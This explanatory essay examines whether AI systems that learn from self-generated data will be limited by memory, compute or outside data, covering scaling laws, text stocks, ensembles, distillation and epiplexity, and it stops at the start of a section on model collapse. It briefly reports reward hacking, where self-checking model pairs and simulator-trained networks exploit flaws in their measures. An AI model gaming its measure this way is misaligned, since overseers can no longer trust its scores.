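# Will AI systems that learn from their own data be limited by memory rather than compute?

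## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text, including web pages, books and computer code. Developers now also train models on material that the models produce themselves, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and some forecasters expect AI systems to eventually learn mainly from this material. Some of them also expect memory to become the main limit on how fast these systems improve, because systems that can produce their own training data would no longer be short of it. Other forecasters expect the main limits to remain data from the outside world and the amount of computation a developer can pay for.

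The dispute is hard to settle as stated, partly because "memory" has at least four meanings and "self-made" is vaguer than it looks.

### How a language model learns

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the longest phase of training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for a prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is one bit for a probability of a half and two bits for a quarter. The penalty falls as the program repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher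 Andrej Karpathy, who compares the task to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² operations. Compute therefore grows with the amount of text the model learns from, wherever that text came from.

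Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a programming task, and the model writes sixteen attempts at it, called rollouts. A verifier, in this case a suite of tests, runs the code, and three attempts pass. Training then makes the tokens in those three more probable and the tokens in the other thirteen less probable, and the slightly changed model writes the next batch of rollouts. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a case where a simple reward signal improved performance on very complex reasoning tasks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder variant, in which unit tests pick out the correct attempts and the model trains only on those. The survey writes the training set at step *t* as the union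 of existing data and generated data, and much of the dispute is about what happens as the generated part grows.

### Data from inside and data from outside

We call training data endogenous when its content comes from the system's own computation, and exogenous when it comes from elsewhere, such as human text, web pages, sensor readings, experimental results or user reactions. Almost all interesting training data is a mixture, so it helps to ask separately where the content came from and where the evaluation of it came from.

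AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its own computation produced every move in its training games, so the games are endogenous. The rules determined which moves were legal and who won. People wrote those rules, but they are short and only had to be written once. After that, the program could score as many games as its hardware could play, with no further information from outside.

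A proof checker is a program that tests each line of a formal proof against the laws of logic. When a model writes a proof, the model produces the content itself, but the checker, which is outside the model, decides whether the proof is valid. This is much like chess, except that chess always starts from the same position, whereas someone or something has to supply the theorems to prove. A system that invents its own theorems may pick ones that nobody cares about.

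An agent that acts in the world can collect data that is still exogenous. A robot, for example, chooses where to point its camera but doesn't determine what the camera records. In one of the best-known statements in the area, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will learn predominantly from experience. They define experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). If the environment is a chess program, the data is endogenous. If it is a chemistry laboratory or a customer's inbox, the useful part of the data is exogenous, and the agent generated it only in the sense that it asked the question. People on either side of the present dispute can therefore cite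 Silver and Sutton without seriously misrepresenting them.

When people rate a model's answers, the content comes from the model but the judgment comes from outside it. *On AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, treats such filtering as a new source of information, and adds that a stricter filter makes each surviving example more informative but leaves fewer of them. Karpathy, in remarks that Willison quotes, expects models to rewrite existing text into better training text for their successors, in what he calls a staircase of improvement. The model produces the wording of such text, but most of the facts come from outside it.

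It is unclear whether data can be purely endogenous, with no outside verdict at all. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) places sources of data on a spectrum from curating outside material, through interaction with an environment, to pure synthesis, where the model "completely detaches from external environments". *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) doubts that pure synthesis can support lasting improvement. It argues that a system that writes its own training data has no internal standard for telling good data from bad, since a text can be coherent and still be false. Adding a second model as a checker does not help much, because the pair tend to end up reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure while missing its purpose. This argument concerns only verdicts, and leaves open how large a share of the *content* a system could make for itself.

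Minqi Jiang's 2023 article *Software²*, in The Gradient, is probably the fullest early case for a large share. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. In what Karpathy had called Software 2.0, the programmer supplies examples and a neural network finds the instructions. Jiang's Software² removes the remaining manual step by having the system search for its own training examples. He proposes searching over programs that generate data, such as a simulator, a family of puzzles or a set of websites, to find the ones that would teach the current model most. One can estimate this from how novel the data is, how uncertain the model is about it, or how far the model's predictions shift after training on it. Many learnable things are useless, so Jiang would also reward variety and keep the search near tasks that people care about. He acknowledges that keeping it too near could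 exclude odd-looking tasks that serve as stepping stones, and he leaves open how near it should be.

Jiang calls the supply of such data "potentially unlimited", but his worked example, an assistant that learns to use the web, keeps using data from the outside world as well as data it produces itself. It trains in a simulation of web pages that is continually corrected against real browsing, and Jiang counts the interactions of hundreds of millions of users as a further stream of training data.

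### Four things called memory

Storage capacity is how many bits of learned information a model's parameters can hold. The Gradient gives the example of the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model, which compresses nearly 5 terabytes of training data into a file of just under 4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size. Jiang calls this a noisy compression, and much of the data must be lost. If a general system had to retain far more than its parameters could hold, storage capacity would be the limit.

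Accelerator memory is the limited amount of very fast memory on an AI chip, which has to hold a running model's parameters and its working data. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* puts the parameters of a "small" 8-billion-parameter model at about 12 gigabytes. The model also needs room for the KV cache, the working data it keeps for every token of the text it is processing. The cache grows with the text, and a model writing a hundred long rollouts at once needs a separate cache for each.

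Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Lecture slides from 2026 by John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford University, use the standard measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a program performs per byte it fetches. In an invented example, a chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations and fetch 4 trillion bytes a second needs to do 250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A model writing a single text does only about two operations with each parameter it fetches, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A comment on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* attributes this imbalance to the geometry of a flat chip, where arithmetic capacity grows with the area but traffic in and out grows with the edge. Doubling the chip's side would then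 quadruple the arithmetic capacity but only double the traffic.

Persistent memory is what a system retains from one task or session to the next. Most deployed language models have little of it built in, because their parameters stop changing when training ends. They could be trained further on each day's work, but the forum post *When Memories Get Good* notes that this tends to end in catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old. The post argues with fair confidence that stored notes, fed back to the model as text, can serve instead for most practical purposes, though it describes the accompanying training scheme as an untested sketch. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* calls for memory that is built deeper into the system's design. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of what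 people can do with their minds.) The post *Memory is the binding constraint*, which the forum LessWrong rejected automatically under its rule against machine-assisted writing, also uses "memory" to mean persistent memory.

A shortage of accelerator memory is a manufacturing problem, whereas persistent memory is limited by the lack of a method for turning experience into lasting skill, since disk space for notes is cheap. Evidence of one shortage is therefore not evidence of the other. Storage capacity is hard to separate from compute in a standard design, because every parameter takes part in processing every token, and adding parameters to store more also requires more compute. For such designs, "storage runs out before compute" hardly makes sense as a separate prediction. It starts to make sense for designs that leave most of their parameters idle on any given token.

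### What it means for a resource to bind

The binding constraint is the resource that would raise capability most if a system had slightly more of it and the same amount of everything else. Which resource that is can change quickly.

A hypothetical small laboratory trains a model by reinforcement learning, and its progress depends only on how many scored rollouts it completes in an hour. Its accelerator memory holds 20 rollouts at a time and each takes ten minutes, so it completes 120 an hour. Its arithmetic units could handle 180, and its customers send in enough fresh problems for 200. Memory is the limit, so buying more arithmetic units would not increase output. The laboratory doubles its memory, which now has room for 240 rollouts an hour, but it completes only 180 because arithmetic has become the limit. It then buys a third more arithmetic units, enough for 240, but completes only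 200 because it runs out of customers' problems. The two purchases have moved the limit from memory to compute, and then to exogenous data.

Real resources are less rigid than this. A programmer can often save memory by computing something twice instead of storing it, and a larger model may learn more from the same text. Because resources can partly replace one another, each has some effect on capability, and comparing them requires a common unit. One option is to compare proportional changes. If capability *C* depends on resources *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the binding one has the largest ∂ln *C* / ∂ln *x*ᵢ, the percentage gain in *C* from one per cent more of that resource. This requires a sensible scale for *C*, which is a strong assumption. The other option is to compare gains per dollar, which can give a different answer. The personal essay *Why AI changes the economics of computer memory*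 uses dollars, and describes a buyer who keeps adding memory as long as the next gigabyte is worth more than it costs. But a buyer who does this for every resource ends up with roughly equal returns on the last dollar spent on each, so no single resource binds. A resource can still bind if money can't buy more of it quickly, such as chips that no factory has capacity to make, or results of an experiment that takes two years.

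### Three claims in one

With the terms fixed, the claim comes apart into three:

- **(a)** Most of the useful training data of general AI systems will be self-made.
- **(b)** Memory, in some stated sense, will then bind before compute does.
- **(c)** Such systems will need little new data from outside.

Claim (c) does not follow from (a). Suppose a drug-discovery system's training data is 99 per cent its own reasoning and 1 per cent laboratory results. Claim (a) is clearly true, but if the reasoning stops being useful for training whenever new results stop arriving, the laboratory limits the system's progress and (c) is false. Nor does (a) follow from (c), since a system that learns very quickly might read one good library of human-written text and need neither more outside data nor much of its own. Claim (b) does not follow from (a) and (c) together, because AlphaZero-style self-play could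 satisfy both and still run out of compute long before it ran out of memory.

An exchange from 2022 shows (a) and (c) in dispute before anyone had connected them to memory. In *A Data limited future*, a short LessWrong post, Hobson (2022) imagined a world where deep learning can master anything given enough data, and getting the data is the hard part. AI in this world can make short videos, and it can make omelettes if it has plenty of robots and eggs. It does not make breakthroughs in AI research, because there are too few examples of breakthroughs to learn from. "The thing humans still hold over the machines is data efficiency," Hobson wrote, and he thought this situation could plausibly last more than a decade.

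Logan Zoellner replied with five objections. Four were that people learn from far less data than Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model of that year; that video offers over a hundred times more material than text; that better training methods ease the data shortage; and that where data has run out, models are already slightly better than people. The other, which is the relevant one here, was that "self-play allows for literally limitless amounts of data". Another commenter, tailcalled, added that this works only for things one can efficiently simulate or practise on.

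Hobson accepted the point for Go and, to some extent, for machine-checked proofs, but not for physics or fusion reactors, which Zoellner thought one could also simulate. A human engineer uses a simulation where it is accurate and fixes it where it is not. A network in training is rewarded according to the simulation's score, so it converges on designs that exploit the simulation's mistakes. Hobson thought that even in mathematics, self-play would teach a model formal proof but not what working mathematicians mean by their looser questions, which it would need human writing to learn. He also doubted that one could train a model to do well on the Putnam, a hard American student competition, from the 240 or so problems in its archive. That doubt looks dated after DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, but his argument about simulations does not depend on it.

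In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov put (a) more strongly than Zoellner had. He regarded generating useful data at scale as the only milestone left before AGI, and wanted models to learn from their own long trains of thought *about* natural data as well as from the data itself. Nobody in the thread proposed memory as the next limit. That idea comes from chip designers and from people frustrated by AI assistants that forget.

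The strongest recent case for something like (c) is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*. It grants that today's algorithms would need enormous amounts of data to learn every job, but expects AI systems doing research to invent an algorithm with far better sample efficiency, meaning that it learns more from each example, until it needs no more examples of a task than a person does. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Forethought's Tom Davidson takes people as proof that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

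The full claim combines positions that different people usually hold for different reasons, and they fit together less well than one might expect. A learner that needs only 20 hours of driving has less use for self-generated practice, and generating less practice puts less strain on the memory of the chips that do it. But if the learner needs only 20 hours because it goes over them internally a million times, then (a) and (c) are both true and the strain on the hardware returns.

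## Is human-made data running short, and how far can it be stretched?

Much of the interest in endogenous data comes from a worry that developers will soon have used all the human writing they can get. In the 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Zoellner expected better training methods to ease a shortage, and researchers have since measured how much these methods help. Several of them make up for missing text by using larger models, so "memory" in this section means storage capacity and the accelerator memory needed to hold the models' parameters.

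### How much text a model needs

As a formula, the rule of thumb for compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models to find the best split, and concluded that N and D should grow together, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and had taken about as much compute.

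With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², or C = 0.3D². A training run of 10²⁷ operations needs √(10²⁷/120) ≈ 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a developer with four times the compute needs only twice as many tokens.

Developers have since moved away from this ratio, which ignores the cost of running the finished model. A company with millions of users saves money with a smaller model, even if that model must be trained on far more text to perform as well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio in such cases at 2,000 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *AI*, a technology newsletter issue (Parekh, 2026). That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters and about 37 for the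 version with 405 billion. The largest laboratories rarely publish the parameter count or the number of training tokens for their best models.

When text runs out depends heavily on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, C = 0.003D², where C is the number of training operations and D is the number of tokens. A run of 10²⁷ operations would then need about 580 trillion tokens but only 290 billion parameters.

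### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. They made the estimate for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and it appears to be the institute's latest, since Parekh still cited it in October 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

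The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and already allows for training on the rest more than once. Multiplying it by four to get 1,200 trillion tokens, on the grounds that models can train on the same text four times, would therefore count the repetition twice.

At 20 tokens per parameter, one training run uses up the stock at 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)² = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The confidence interval for the stock gives a range of 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run would use up the stock at 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which the largest runs have already passed. Presumably their developers use a lower ratio, add generated text, or spend much of the compute on reinforcement learning.

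Public text is also a small part of what people say and write. Parekh quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that everyone on earth together generates about 100 trillion words a day. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so 300 trillion tokens come to a little over two days of human language. Most of that language is private or unrecorded, and developers are short of the part they can download.

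Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year. On a stock of 300 trillion tokens, 3 per cent adds 9 trillion a year, and humans didn't write all of the new text. Parekh reports that researchers at the firm Graphite found the AI-written share of new English articles on the web passed half in late 2024 and then levelled off.

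### When training runs will reach the limit

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its overview lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took more. According to Parekh, the New York Times reported in an October article on the arithmetic of data centres that Astra took "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10²⁷. He also gives the Times's figure for GPT-1, the first model in the series, as 18 quintillion, and says that Astra took fifty million times as many, which works out at 9 × 10²⁶. Parekh says the Times built on Epoch AI's estimates, so its figure doesn't independently confirm them.

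The hardware allows a rough check of the Times figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The run lasted 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which gives no source for that. Nvidia's chips of that generation peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI ran 100,000 of them at 40 per cent of peak, the total comes to between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The 40 per cent is a guess, and 8-bit arithmetic could double the result, but the Times figure looks about right.

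A run of this size would need nearly 58 trillion tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, about a fifth of the estimated stock. It would need fewer if much of the compute went into something other than pretraining, and PC Gamer reports that a large part apparently went into "safety and alignment".

Getting from 10²⁷ to 2.7 × 10²⁸ takes a 27-fold increase, or about two years at a fivefold yearly rise, which points to autumn 2028. Uncertainty about the stock alone widens that to between mid-2027 and early 2030. *Will we run out of data?* also gives a median projection of 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032. Growth may be slowing somewhat. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At threefold a year, a 27-fold increase takes three years, or less if chips also become cheaper.

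The hardware for such a run should exist by then. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that by the end of 2027, one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* (Construction Physics) estimates that GPT-4's run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At that size, 225 runs come to 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month, so the site could use up the stock in about six months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects a run on 400,000 GPUs next, according to Infobae. A run with four times Astra's compute would need about 115 trillion tokens, slightly more than the low end of the estimated stock.

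So far, shortages of chips and time seem to have limited pretraining more than a shortage of text has. Josh You of Epoch AI, interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs of the kind then in use. Such a run would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible" while the company needed them for customers and experiments. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to strong market pressure and to the extra time and compute a larger run would have taken.

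### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to stretch a fixed body of text is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), fitted a formula for what the repetition is worth:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, found to be about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Four passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to between 10 and 11 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than about 16 times. Each pass uses as much compute as the first, but the model stays the same size, so repetition uses no extra memory in either sense used in this section.

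Kim and colleagues found that another pass over the same data can harm a model, whereas in this formula it can at worst have no effect. When they trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, its predictions on unseen text began to get worse after enough passes. This is overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, and left most of the affected runs out when they fitted their formula.

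Another approach is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, so its tasks are the same on every pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that diffusion models kept improving over many more passes than ordinary ones did. Ordinary models were better when compute was limited, and diffusion models overtook them only when compute was plentiful relative to the text. Like plain repetition, this approach mostly requires more compute.

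A developer can also have a model rewrite the text between passes. In experiments by Yang (2026) that held training compute equal, documents synthesised from a fixed collection kept improving a model after plain repetition had stopped helping.

### Larger models and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can be trained from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of text so that they could spend far more compute on it than anyone normally would. Under the 20-to-1 rule, that much text calls for a model with 10 million parameters and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, but they trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

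Their baseline, standard training with the best number of passes and the best model size, reached a loss of 3.75 on unseen text. The loss is the average penalty described earlier, here with natural logarithms, so 3.75 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of 2.4 per cent. Larger models hardly helped. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

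Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay. At every training step, weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it back up. A pattern that recurs throughout the text does this, and a quirk of one document mostly doesn't. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1. The best value for the largest models turned out to be 3.2, and with that setting larger models became reliably better again. The losses followed the curve

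L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The last term is the loss an infinitely large model would reach. For the 1.4-billion model the first term is already down to about 0.035, so all the parameters anyone could add beyond that size would gain very little.

The second improvement was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which makes an ensemble. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. Kim and colleagues borrow an explanation from theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li: a text often contains several clues to what comes next, a single model tends to learn one of them, and models that start differently learn different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than projected for an infinitely large single model. As the number and size of the models in the ensemble increase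 without limit, the projected loss falls to 3.17, which corresponds to a typical probability of 4.2 per cent. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

That figure comes from extrapolating one fitted curve from another. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as standard training on 3.75 times as much text. The table compares resource use with that of the 10-million-parameter run, with compute calculated from 6ND and the number of passes.

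| Trained on 200 million tokens | Result | Parameters needed to run it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 300-million model, 16 passes | Loss of 3.57 | 30× | 480× |
| One 1.4-billion model, 8 passes | Equals baseline with 2.09 times the text | 140× | 1,120× |
| Five 1.4-billion models, 16 passes each | Equals baseline with 3.75 times the text | 700× | 11,200× |
| One 300-million model taught by an ensemble of eight | Loss of 3.36 | 30× | Over 3,800× |

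The baseline also uses large models and repeated passes, so only part of each multiple is the price of the improvement.

The last row is an example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The ensemble generated text without a prompt, and a new model trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. Distillation worked even when teacher and student were the same size. A 300-million-parameter model distilled from another 300-million-parameter model reached about the loss projected for an infinitely large single model.

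Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving in data on mathematical text, but this result needs more caution. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the whole collection. But the single model used the original training settings, and switching to smaller batches had by itself raised the average on the 4-billion-token sample from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. A better-tuned run on the full collection might well have beaten the ensemble. Training the ensemble needn't have taken much more compute than training the single model, since training eight models for a little over two passes each through the sample takes about as much arithmetic as training one model for one pass through the full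 collection. Running the ensemble does take eight times the memory.

Nobody knows whether gains like these hold at the scale of the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate for every method as they added text, so the saving would stay fivefold. But the whole stock of public text is nearly 190,000 times larger than their largest sample.

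### What scarce text does to the demand for compute and memory

A developer who can't get more text needs more compute to reach a given level of ability, but each further operation also achieves less, so a shortage of text raises the value of compute only in part. The fitted curves suggest that, in the runs with strong weight decay, one per cent more parameters would have lowered the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model by about 0.0004, and one per cent more text would have lowered it by about 0.0035. By the definition of a binding constraint used here, exogenous data was binding in that experiment by a factor of about ten.

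The largest laboratories still have text to spare, since a run like Astra's needs only a fifth of the stock under the 20-to-1 rule, so more compute still lets them train a larger model on more unused text. This should change gradually as runs approach 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The methods that save text will probably help less at that point than their headline figures suggest, because they need spare compute. If a laboratory could get the full fivefold saving, it would be like having a fivefold larger stock, which would raise the limit about 27-fold and delay it by another two years. But an ensemble trained on the entire stock in the same proportions as the five-model one would take about 3 × 10³² operations, and at a fivefold yearly rise the largest runs won't reach that for nearly eight years. Laboratories already have enough compute to train this way on small, valuable collections, such as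 a few billion tokens of specialised text.

Memory demand also rises, though by less than compute demand. With a fixed amount of text, training compute is proportional to the total number of parameters times the number of passes. The five-model ensemble has 700 times the parameters of the 10-million-parameter model and makes 16 passes, which gives the 11,200 in the table (700 × 16). So a method that increases the number of parameters increases compute by at least the same factor, and usually by more. A developer can also train the members of an ensemble one at a time, so that accelerator memory has to hold only one of them.

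This reasoning applies to standard designs. Memory might grow faster than compute in designs that leave most of their parameters unused on any given token. Even for standard designs, the calculation includes the space that parameters take up but not memory bandwidth.

The extra memory can also be temporary, because distillation can move most of an ensemble's advantage into a model an eighth of its size. In the experiment that showed this, the student model learned partly from text its teachers had written, so this way of saving memory also uses endogenous data.

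## Can a system learn anything new from data it made itself?

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a small model learned partly from text written by a teacher model of the same size, and ended up better than the teacher. The teacher was trained only on the same 200 million tokens that the student had, so its text can't have contained any further facts about the world. A well-known theorem seems to rule out such gains, and resolving the conflict depends on what "new" means. In this section, memory means only storage capacity.

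### The data processing inequality

Let W be some fact about the outside world, X the data a system holds about it, and Y anything the system computes from X. If nothing else from outside enters the computation, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and a messenger reports the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and a thousand essays based only on the report contain no more than that together.

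A second version of the theorem applies to single objects. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces an object and c is a constant. A language model picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, so its parameters, prompts and a short seed determine everything it writes. By this measure, a trillion tokens of its output therefore contain hardly more information than the model itself.

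Neither version accounts for how much work it takes to extract the information. The first also holds only if no outside information enters between X and Y, so it doesn't apply if a laboratory tests the system's guesses along the way.

### What a limited learner does not yet have

The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so in the theorem's terms, someone who knows the rules has no uncertainty left about the best move. But no computer could work through the game's roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Chess is similar. By either classical measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from training on it. Yet as Finzi and colleagues point out, although the rules and training algorithm are short, AlphaZero's parameters ended up holding megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

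Through self-play, a system can work out consequences of what it already has and put them in a form it can use. How useful this is depends on the subject. Good Go moves follow from the rules of the game. The properties of a new alloy may follow from known physics but take more computation to work out than anyone has available. The name of a customer's dog doesn't follow from anything the system has.

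### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited compute can extract from data, which they call epiplexity. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and then the data itself in a code based on those probabilities. Only programs that finish within T steps qualify. The best program P* is the one that minimises

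|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average length of the coded data. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The second term, for that same program, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this learner.

Suppose a dataset takes a million bits to send uncompressed. A 50,000-bit program cuts the rest of the message to 600,000 bits, for a total of 650,000. A more elaborate program of 120,000 bits cuts the rest to 580,000, but the total rises to 700,000. If no other program gives a smaller total than the first, the epiplexity is that program's size, 50,000 bits. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity because no program shortens the message, and an endlessly repeated pattern has almost none because a tiny program can generate it.

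In practice the program is a trained neural network, so epiplexity is roughly how much a learner ends up storing. A quick way to estimate it is to record the model's loss on each new batch of training data, subtract the loss the finished model would have had, and add up the differences. The sum is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. This estimate tends to be several times higher than the one from the more rigorous method Finzi and colleagues also use, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

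Finzi and colleagues' main theorem on creating information concerns pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. For a learner limited to fast programs, the output contains nearly n bits of entropy, although only k went in. So a deterministic computation can create information for a limited observer. But the theorem covers only random-looking information, which is useless for learning. For structure, they prove only that some datasets have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which guarantees very little. Both results also rest on the standard, unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

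The evidence that computation can create *learnable* structure is therefore experimental. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had stored little information. Under rule 30, they learned nothing. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and stored a great deal of information. The programs for the three rules are nearly the same length and take the same amount of compute to run, so the compute used to make a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

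Another experiment used a collection of human chess games and changed only the order of presentation. Some models saw the moves and then the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to work out the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict, but the models trained on it stored more structure. After further training, they matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

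A learner can also acquire skills that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of symbols from a random table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the model, which learned to infer the missing part from the sequence. The program that generated the data had the whole table, so it never had to infer anything. The researchers compare this to a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries: a model that can predict the culprit's name must have solved the crime, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the book.

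The measure counts structure whether or not it is useful, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. Their direct measurements on natural data were limited to models with at most 160 million parameters. The amount of structure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator used to teach a risk model about market crises. If the learner receives the simulator's code, there may be almost nothing left to learn from its output.

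Extra compute can have the same effect. Finzi and colleagues let some models work through the intermediate rows of rule 54 one step at a time. Above a certain compute budget, these models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the short rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Models that predicted the last row directly had to store a growing number of patterns. A system that is short of compute may therefore need more storage capacity, which makes it harder to say which of the two runs out first. Finzi and colleagues think this case is unusual, and expect extra compute to reveal more structure in most natural data.

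A learner with too little memory can also need far more data. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Ran Raz about learners that must find a hidden subset of n positions. Each example gives the learner a random string of n bits and tells it whether the number of ones in the hidden positions is odd. A learner that can store about n² bits needs only slightly more than n examples, because it can solve them as simultaneous equations. With substantially less memory, it needs exponentially many examples.

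### How a model collapses on its own output

Suppose a model has learned that one-word weather reports are "rain" 90 per cent of the time, "snow" 9 per cent and "hail" 1 per cent. It writes 100 reports. A second model learns its probabilities by counting the words in those reports, then writes 100 of its own for a third model, and so on.

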